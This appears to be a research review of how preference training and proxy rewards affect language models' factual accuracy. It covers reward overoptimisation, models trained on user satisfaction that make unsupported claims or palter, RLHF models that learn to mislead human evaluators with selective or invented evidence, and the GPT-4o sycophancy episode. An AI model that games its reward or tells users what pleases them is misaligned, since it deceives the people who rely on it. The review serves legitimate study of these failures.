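| Polished, correct | 1 | 30% | 44% | 40% | 22% |
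| Plain, wrong | 0 | 45% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Showy, wrong | 2 | 5% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Share correct | | 50% | 55% | 43% | 23% |
| Mean reward | | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.37 | 1.73 |

The reward climbs throughout training, while accuracy rises a little and then collapses. At the start, style is good evidence that an answer is correct, because 35% of answers score above zero and six in seven of those are correct. Correct answers average 0.6 points and wrong ones 0.2, so the covariance between reward and correctness is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.10. Accuracy improves early on mostly because the policy gives fewer plain, wrong answers, which made up nearly half of its answers at the start.

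The improvement ends when the two averages meet, at a 1/β of about 0.88. By then the plain, wrong answers have lost much of their share, and the showy ones have raised the average for wrong answers. At 1/β = 2, wrong answers average 1.72 points and correct ones 0.92, and the covariance is about −0.20. Most of the probability is now on the polished, correct answer and the showy, wrong one, and each further unit of 1/β multiplies the odds of the showy one over the polished one by about 2.7.

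A developer who checked the reward on the starting model's answers would have found that it favoured correct ones. Yet training on that reward still led the policy to give false answers more than three times out of four. The check is useful only if the developer repeats it on the policy's own answers as training goes on.

The outcome reverses if the showy, wrong answer scores 1 instead of 2. The reward still ignores accuracy, but the share of correct answers rises steadily, reaching 81% at 1/β = 3. As 1/β grows further, the share approaches 86%, because the policy ends up giving only the top-scoring answers, in the same proportions as the starting model did, and six in seven of those are correct. Leaving accuracy out of the reward makes it possible for accuracy to fall, but whether it does depends on which answers score highest.

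The same thing happens without any training when a developer uses best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the model and returns the one with the highest reward. With the original rewards, the share of correct answers rises from 50% with one draw to 69% with five, then falls to 59% with ten and 21% with 30, when the draws usually include at least one showy, wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching rule for best-of-n sampling that uses an answer's rank among the model's possible answers instead of its exponential reward.

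### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers had often seen policies get worse as their proxy reward rose, but measuring the effect carefully would have required a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, whose "gold" scores they treated as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy and could track the proxy and gold scores together without collecting human judgements.

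They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score's gain closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

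where a sets the initial gain and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. (The original paper calls these α and β, but that β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so the whole gain has gone at twice the distance of the peak. Under reinforcement learning, this happens at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, as the researchers acknowledge.

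The team chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b and reached better gold scores. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A policy five times larger gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

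Gao and colleagues suspect that the gold score falls because the policy moves to answers unlike the ones that trained the reward model. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They compare this with the incomplete proxies in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, since in both cases the score doesn't account for something that matters. Random error in the proxy wouldn't be enough to make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with a higher proxy score then selects for both quality and noise, so each extra proxy point brings half a gold point on average, and the gold score keeps rising.

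Their paper gives the results for a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, one of the small reward models picked "A sponge". With 30, it picked an answer about stirring liquids, and with 100, a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.15 to −0.34.

With 30,000 samples, the reward model scored an answer about potholes highest, and the gold judge gave it 0.55, more than it had given the sponge answer. The gold judge is itself a learned reward model, and it can score a wrong answer above a right one. So the curves show one reward model's score falling while the policy optimises another's, which is different from showing that accuracy falls. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and that an experiment with an artificial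 judge leaves this problem out.

The experiment also left a gap about data, because the team found no tidy rule for how the curves change with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the ceiling. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further can't raise the ceiling, because the comparisons don't contain the information needed to choose better answers. Data raise it very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

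To test this, the team used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score it reached with best-of-n sampling on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The trend also held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

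This work changes how to read the earlier curves, because the point at which optimisation stops helping depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on, as well as on its size. A safe distance for one reward model may therefore be too far for another. But the team didn't train any policies. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and their law describes the height of the gold score's peak, not how steeply the score falls afterwards. The comparisons also came from the gold judge, so each carried some information about the gold score. By contrast, more comparisons from raters who can't check a fact wouldn't raise the maximum accuracy a model could reach on that fact.

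### Which mistakes in the reward do harm

The formula for the best policy doesn't describe how training gets there, which can affect the result. PPO and GRPO are policy gradient methods, which learn from answers that the policy samples. An improbable answer is rarely sampled, so it has little influence on the updates, however high its reward. In the simplest mathematical version, the push on an answer equals its advantage multiplied by its current probability.

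In the four-answer example, this helps accuracy for a while. The average reward at the start is 0.4, so the showy, wrong answer has an advantage of 1.6, but the policy gives it only 5% of the time, so its push is 0.08. The polished, correct answer has an advantage of 0.6, but the policy gives it 30% of the time, so its push is 0.18. If you follow the equations forward with no KL penalty, the share of correct answers climbs above 80%, compared with a peak of about 55% in the table, so a training run that stopped early would look like a success. If training continues, the showy, wrong answer takes over and almost every answer ends up false.

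*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) uses this dependence on probability to sort errors in the proxy reward by their effects. An error here is any difference between an answer's proxy reward and its true value, whether the reward model misjudged the answer or the designers left out a quality.

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on the true objective |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can end on the bad answer |
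| A bad answer scores above the starting average but below the best answer, and starts out more probable than the best | Harmful: training can get stuck on the bad answer for a long time |
| An answer gets the wrong score, but one below the starting average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives gets the wrong score | Harmless if training is short enough |
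| A mediocre answer scores too low, and starts out more probable than the best | Can help: training passes over it and reaches the best answer sooner |

Surprisingly, some errors in the reward help training. The researchers simulated a policy with one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8, and several bad ones worth −1. When they trained on these true values, the policy moved toward the mediocre answer, because it was more probable at the start, and stayed there. When they wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moved directly to the excellent one. They prove that training on the true values can delay learning the excellent answer for an arbitrarily long time if that answer is rare enough at the start.

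The same mechanism makes the second kind of harmful error easy to miss for a developer who checks only how the reward ranks answers. A reward can rank a true answer first and still produce a policy that gives a false one, if the false answer scores fairly well and the policy already gives it often.

The result about improbable answers is not very reassuring, because the proof requires their starting probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. An answer too rare to matter in a short run can dominate after longer training, as the showy, wrong answer does in the example.

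The theory is highly simplified. It covers a single prompt, uses a policy much simpler than a neural network, and assumes updates are computed exactly rather than estimated from samples. Shang and colleagues therefore tested two of its predictions on real language models.

The first was about partial credit. They gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, prompts with two formatting constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. Under one reward, each satisfied constraint earned half a point. Under the other, the model earned a point only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When it initially satisfied the two about equally often, either reward usually worked. The researchers also found opposite cases, where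 partial credit worked despite a large initial difference and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

The other test examined how to choose a reward model. Developers usually compare reward models by how often they rank a better answer above a worse one, which counts every misranking equally. The researchers devised a version that ignores a misranking when all the worse answers score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make those answers more probable. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than the standard one did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to misrankings of improbable answers, which the theory also recommends, didn't consistently help.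 The theory therefore explains how a reward could damage accuracy or leave it unchanged, but it can't yet reliably predict which will happen with a particular reward model, so developers still have to train the policy and check its answers.

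## What preference training does to factual accuracy

Several research teams have compared the accuracy of language models before and after training on general preference rewards, which rate an answer's overall quality. These comparisons are easy to misread because most finished models have also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses no reward, so a reward that leaves out accuracy can't cause a drop in accuracy during SFT.

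### Much of the fall comes before any reward

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested models after each stage. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's preferences.) They started with the pretrained Llama-7B and three pretrained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The training data came from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had picked the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. For SFT, the models imitated the chosen answers from about 100,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one copy of each SFT model with PPO and another with DPO.

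The study measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch models that repeat common falsehoods. Each model was given four or five possible answers to each question and had to repeat the correct one. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the four models and both training methods, mostly because of SFT.

That 25% decrease is almost certainly relative. The same paper reports a 31% improvement on a test of ethics, where the average error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%, which is a 31% cut only relative to the starting rate. If the 25% is calculated the same way, a model that began with 40% of the TruthfulQA questions right would end with 30%. This would also explain why the researchers call the decrease slight in their chart's caption.

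Some of the fall could be due to the format of the answers. A model presumably gets no credit for an answer that doesn't repeat any of the options, and the smallest model gave such answers about 8% of the time even before training. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened after training. In the sample output they print, the model gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one.

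They expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research found larger models no more trustworthy by default. That is a weak reason, since a comparison between models doesn't show how training changes them. The result is best treated as a finding about small models from 2023 and one dataset.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a much larger model, Llama-2 70B, and worked out part of the reason. They measured factual precision, the share of checkable claims in an answer that evidence supports, using an automatic scorer that splits each answer into single claims and checks each one. The main test asked for biographies of 183 people, and Wikipedia covers most of the details about them.

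| Stage of training | Factual precision | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |

SFT on 3,200 human-written answers lowered precision by 8.4 points, and DPO lowered it by another 2.4. The first comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to show the pretrained model five examples to get the output they wanted, and it then made far fewer claims per biography than the SFT model.

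### Training on facts the model doesn't have

Lin and colleagues suspected that SFT did harm because the example answers contained facts the model had never learned. They tested this on a smaller model, Llama-2 7B.

The pretrained model's biographies had a precision of 39.1% when it wrote them unaided and 55.4% when a search tool supplied relevant documents. The team then used SFT to train the model on each set, which gave a precision of 37.9% with the unaided biographies and 35.7% with the more accurate, aided ones. Precision fell much further, to 23.5%, when the team used DPO with the aided biographies as the preferred answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers. The resulting model made 35 false claims per biography.

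The likely explanation is that a model can learn to state a kind of fact more easily than it can learn the facts themselves. Suppose a paediatrician writes a training answer about honey that includes the exact temperature needed to kill botulism spores. If the model didn't learn that figure in pretraining, the example may teach it that good medical answers contain exact temperatures. It will then give temperatures in other answers where it has no basis for them.

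Accuracy collapsed under DPO even though the preferred answers were more accurate on the whole, so rewarding style at the expense of truth doesn't explain the result. The covariance rule in the preceding section doesn't cover this case either, because it describes a policy that shifts probability among answers it already gives. Here the preferred answers came from a system with access to documents that the policy didn't have.

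Unfamiliar facts don't fully explain the 70-billion-parameter model's loss of precision. When the researchers replaced the human-written examples in SFT with the pretrained model's own answers, precision on biographies rose to 48.5%, recovering a little under half of the loss. On another test set, precision fell by about a point.

### More true claims and more false ones

The preference reward in the DPO stage came from the SFT model rather than from people. Lin and colleagues used a method called self-rewarding, in which the SFT model rated its own answers from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the instruction. The DPO-trained model then beat the SFT model in 72.9% of comparisons on a general test of helpfulness, as judged by a version of GPT-4.

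The researchers attribute the extra errors to a preference for longer and more detailed answers. Biographies became 22% longer, and answers on two other sets of factual questions became more than 60% longer. But the effect on accuracy differed a lot between the three tests.

| Test | Precision before DPO | Precision after DPO | True claims added per answer | False claims added per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
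| Biographies | 44.7% | 42.3% | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| Alpaca Fact | 38.6% | 41.6% | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| FAVA | 54.4% | 52.9% | 6.9 | 1.0 |

After training, precision rose on Alpaca Fact, which consists of 241 factual requests from a general set of instructions. It fell slightly on FAVA, which consists of 141 knowledge-heavy instructions from several sources, even though nearly all the added claims were true. It fell because the researchers average the precision of each answer, so an answer with five claims counts as much as one with fifty. If you pool all the claims in the FAVA answers instead, precision rises from about 45% before training to 51% after.

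False claims per answer went up on all three tests. Precision matters to someone who will act on a single sentence, because it is the chance that the sentence is right. For a long medical answer in which any false sentence could do harm, the number of false claims matters more.

The biographies probably did worse because many of the people are obscure. Lin and colleagues compare the models' biographies of a well-known actor, Ji Sung, and a little-known one, Marianne McAndrew. All the models wrote detailed and mostly correct accounts of Ji Sung. The SFT model trained further with ordinary DPO wrote an equally detailed account of McAndrew, but much of it was wrong. A reward for detail does much more damage when the model lacks the details, which fits the earlier result that a biased reward does most harm on questions where the policy is uncertain.

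Meta's own chat version of Llama-2 70B, trained on proprietary data, did worst on the biographies, with a precision of 33.2% and nearly 44 false claims per biography. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that commercial training can also encourage false claims. That may well be true, but they could test only the finished model, so they couldn't separate the effect of Meta's preference training from that of its SFT.

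### Good news without evidence

A model can also please a rater in ways other than adding detail. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models trained for immediate user satisfaction in a simulated shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for its truth.

In their test, a shopper wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of product details. The researchers varied the table's entry for the cheapest of three products, so that it showed the feature was present, showed it was absent, or gave no information about it. They chose the cheapest product because a shopper would be happiest to hear that it had the feature. Another language model classified each of the assistant's claims. These are the results for Llama-3-8b.

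| The assistant's information | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of answers earned the top satisfaction rating. Averaged over the three conditions, the assistant's claims matched its information 71% of the time before training and 44% after. But when the product had the feature, the assistant became more accurate. If the assistant always had the information and more than about 78% of products had the desired feature, the same training would have raised its overall accuracy. A test made up mostly of questions whose true answers are welcome could therefore show no loss of accuracy.

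Liang and colleagues also tried to find out whether the model had lost track of the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave to an option as its belief. They then calculated

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |\,\text{correlation between belief and claim}\,|$$

The index is 0 when the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. (A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would also score 0, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs.) Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model mostly still had the right information but had become less likely to report it. If so, this failure differs from the one in the biographies, where the model supplied facts it had never learned. The conclusion depends on treating multiple-choice probabilities as beliefs,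 which is common but debatable.

Some of the misleading answers contained only true statements. Liang and colleagues call this "paltering", as when an assistant mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points in the shop. It also became more harmful, and after training it reduced the value of shoppers' decisions more than unsupported claims did. A measure like factual precision would miss this, because the sentence about strong returns is true.

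The effects were much smaller outside the shop. In 2,400 other scenarios the researchers wrote, covering 100 kinds of assistant, unsupported claims rose by about 9 points, compared with 56 in the shop. On political questions they rose by about 4. These smaller figures are also less reliable, because a language model labelled the answers and people barely agreed with one another on what the labels should be. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction can make a model assert what pleases people when they can't check it, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

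### The misleading-humans experiment

If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, preference training might also make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show this happening under standard training, without building in any incentive to mislead.

In one task, Llama-2-7B answered questions about stories averaging about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The team trained it with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. In the other task, a coding model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two easiest of the problem's tests. The researchers chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people check programs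 with two or three simple tests.

They then had 45 people judge the answers, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and paid them more for correct judgments. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed correctness. With the reward model made for the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The trained model had learned to support its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs passed the evaluators' own tests but were still partly wrong, and they had become harder to read.

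Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reran the story task with the Chatbot Arena reward model and found that accuracy fell slightly as the reward rose, as in the original. But the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The cause was in the published code, which cut every story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question, and for 86–88% of the examples it wasn't. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the story. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could only make the argument sound more convincing.

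The team then repeated the training with the full story available to both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To see which change mattered, they brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that couldn't see the story, but kept the newer language model and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. However, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, even though the text was missing again. This doesn't fit the explanation in the team's summary, that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking. The newer language model or the reasoning step probably mattered too. Each run took eight high-end processors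 about three days, and the team didn't have the resources for the further runs that would have settled it.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model by design, to represent a rater who has no time to read it. They also argued that cutting long texts is common in reinforcement learning software and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

This reply has some merit, because people do rate answers they can't check, and a parent reading about honey is in much the same position. But the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as standard practice. Its human evaluators could also see the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. And no developer who wanted correct answers would deliberately train a model on questions that are mostly unanswerable.

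Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, retrain a model on the programming task, or test the other reward model for the story task, which also lacked the story. They found that about 30% of the programming problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit. The programs had the same limit, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. They would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in the programming task.

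The programming result therefore still holds for now, with some doubt. So does the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained story model. But the claim that standard preference training produced that model no longer holds, because the model came from a setup in which correct answers were seldom possible and could never be recognised as correct.

### Whether accuracy falls in general

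Preference training sometimes makes language models more accurate, and these experiments don't establish that it usually makes them less accurate. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA questions about twice as often as the original GPT-3. Their labelers were instructed to consider truthfulness, so the reward covered some of what the test measured. In the corrected story experiment, a reward model with access to the evidence also helped the policy become more accurate.

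The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that accuracy suffers when the policy lacks a fact, the reward favours a full or welcome answer over an admission of ignorance, and whoever gives the reward can't check the answer. The obscure biographies, the shop and the shortened stories all came close to meeting these conditions, though the judge that rewarded the biographies was a language model. The covariance rule also predicts harm under these conditions, because false answers tend to score higher than honest admissions.

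The effect sizes don't carry over to other systems. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and most of the teams trained them with a single preference reward. Commercial developers combine several rewards, some of which can score correctness directly.

TruthfulQA scores are an especially poor basis for a general conclusion. Li and colleagues had models pick answers from a list and found that truthfulness fell after preference training. Lin and colleagues had models write their own answers to the same questions and scored the text by its overlap with reference answers. They found that two standard measures of overlap moved in opposite directions after DPO, and attributed this to the longer answers.

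### When users supply the reward

A developer can tell paid raters to check facts, give them time to do so, and pay a bonus for being right. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button, by contrast, is rating an answer to their own question. They often don't know the correct answer, and they may badly want a particular one. Votes on Chatbot Arena fall in between, since users there ask their own questions but have to compare two answers.

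In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that gave more weight to user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user feedback probably increased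 the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The company calls this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data. It is also unclear how new the data were. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first post about the episode, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as part of how the company teaches its models in general, so perhaps only their use as a separate reward was new.

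Neither post reports factual accuracy before and after the update. The episode is evidence that a reward from users can worsen a quality the model's designers care about, but it is only indirect evidence about factual accuracy, because a model can encourage a rash decision without stating anything false. A link to accuracy is still plausible, since a model that validates whatever a user believes will sometimes validate a false belief.

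The company's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had gone into the reward, and a model that has learned to win users' approval will tend to do well on such a measure. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the numbers were positive.

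The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Until then, the company had used tests for hallucination, meaning made-up facts, mostly to track progress. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

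## Whether training for warmth makes models less accurate

A general preference reward mixes many qualities, so it is hard to tell which of them reduces accuracy. Training for a single style makes the cause easier to identify, and researchers have studied warmth more closely than any other style. But the best-known experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, so it can show a side effect of teaching a model to sound warm but not what happens when training maximises a warmth score.

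### Warm replies as training examples

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, drew 1,617 conversations, spread evenly over six kinds of request, from ShareGPT, a public collection donated by ChatGPT users. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to sound warmer, instructing it to keep the exact meaning and factual accuracy, and compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. They used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the warm replies, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

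The tests consisted of 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions), plus 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the medical questions so that "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

After warmth training, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. According to a summary of the study by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, most models will confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

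The researchers also added a personal remark to each question, a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London"), or both.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

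The figures for wrong beliefs come from a separate analysis, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. A wrong belief widened that gap by about four points, so the warm models would have made most of the extra errors without it.

The paper's summary says that errors increased by 10 to 30 points. That range presumably describes particular models and kinds of message, since the average increases are about 5 to 12 points.

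### What the controls rule out

The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. The exception was the small Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only these tests would have found no problem with four of the five models.

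Answer length doesn't explain the errors either. The warm models wrote shorter answers (an average of 734 characters, against 877), and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warmth training from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The most important control tested whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have done the same damage. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below, depending on the model and the type of message. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included only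 two cold models, so the journal version strengthened this evidence.

The comparison with cold models doesn't rule out fine-tuning itself as a cause, because a cold style might improve accuracy. If fine-tuning on these conversations lowered accuracy by four points and coldness raised it by four, the cold models' accuracy would appear unchanged. Roughly half of the warm models' loss would then come from the fine-tuning rather than from warmth.

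The researchers suspect that training for warmth makes models less accurate because of a pattern in human writing. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so pretraining text may link warm language with accommodating content. Training a model to use warmer language could then make its content more accommodating too. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

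### Losing accuracy without becoming warmer

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of accuracy to distribution shift, a mismatch between the text a model trains on and the text it later handles. ShareGPT consists largely of long, varied conversations, while the tests ask single factual questions. A model that adapts to the conversations may get worse at the questions, regardless of the replies' tone.

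To separate the two causes, they rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions of it. They kept the original replies in the first and rewrote every reply in the second using the Oxford study's warmth instructions. In the third, "adaptive" version, they matched the tone to the topic: direct for facts and code, firm for mistaken claims, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for personal troubles. They then used SFT to train three models of about eight billion parameters (Llama, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model) on each version.

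They tested the models on 11 datasets with 6,716 questions in all. The datasets covered the subjects of the Oxford study as well as logic, code, medical reasoning, safe refusals and agreement with the user's opinions. One of the datasets was CounselBench, in which GPT-4o rates the empathy of answers to mental-health questions from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the three models.

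| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| GSM8K | 68% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| CounselBench | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Training on the original replies lowered accuracy by five to seven points on the first three tests, even though it made the models less empathetic. Training on warm replies lowered it by about the same amount, so for these models and this dataset, the warm tone caused no consistent further loss of accuracy.

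The results behind these averages varied considerably between models. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen3 each scored four points lower when trained on warm replies than when trained on the original replies, while DeepSeek scored nine points higher. With 500 questions, a four-point difference could easily be chance. But the Oxford team found an effect of only 4.9 points on TriviaQA, so this experiment can't rule out an effect of that size on a single model.

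Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples whose subjects matched those of the tests, and trained the models on warm and adaptive versions of it. Most of the damage disappeared. Warm training changed TriviaQA and TruthfulQA scores by at most three points, even though none of the training questions came from either test. The researchers attribute the improvement to the closer match between training and testing. But the new dataset was also less than a third as large, so the models may have forgotten less because they were trained less.

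One result from the smaller dataset points the other way. MASK, the source of the Oxford team's disinformation prompts, pressures a model to assert something false. Shi and colleagues used it to check whether the model then contradicts its own beliefs and whether those beliefs are true. Training on warm replies lowered this honesty score in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. The versions trained on adaptive replies scored 7 to 29 points higher than the warm ones. Both versions were trained on the same questions, so the kind of reply clearly mattered. But the adaptive replies included firm corrections of mistaken users, and the team trained no version with a neutral tone on this dataset, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from warmth doing harm and how much from firmness helping.

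### Warmth from instructions alone

A developer can also make a model warmer by changing its system prompt, which involves no training and so can't cause forgetting. The Oxford team found that such prompts also lowered accuracy, but less than fine-tuning did and less consistently.

Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and the small Llama, including the Oxford team's warmth prompt and an instruction to give direct, accurate answers without emotional language.

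| Test | GPT-4o-mini, direct prompt | GPT-4o-mini, warm prompt | Llama, direct prompt | Llama, warm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.2% | 62.0% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 82.0% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| MedQA | 75.6% | 73.2% | 55.0% | 42.6% |
| Medical reasoning | 60.9% | 63.3% | 43.4% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K | 91.5% | 84.6% | 39.0% | 64.6% |

These results cast doubt on the claim in the paper's title. Llama lost more than 16 points on TruthfulQA and half its score on medical reasoning without any fine-tuning, so distribution shift from training can't have caused these drops. The direct prompt also told the models to focus on accuracy, which may account for some of the difference. Llama's big gain in maths probably has little to do with warmth. The researchers suggest the longer prompt helped it organise its reasoning.

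Some prompts improved both accuracy and warmth. One that put accuracy first and warmth second raised Llama's TruthfulQA score to 79.9%, its MedQA score to 58.6% and its empathy rating from 3.47 to 3.78. The warm prompt raised the empathy rating much more, to 4.67, but reduced accuracy.

### Why the two studies disagree

Their controls have different weaknesses. The cold replies were rewritten in the same way as the warm ones, but coldness could itself have affected accuracy. Shi and colleagues' original replies had no added tone, but they hadn't been rewritten, and a capable language model may improve a reply while changing its tone. That might be why DeepSeek did worse on several tests after training on the original replies than on the warm ones.

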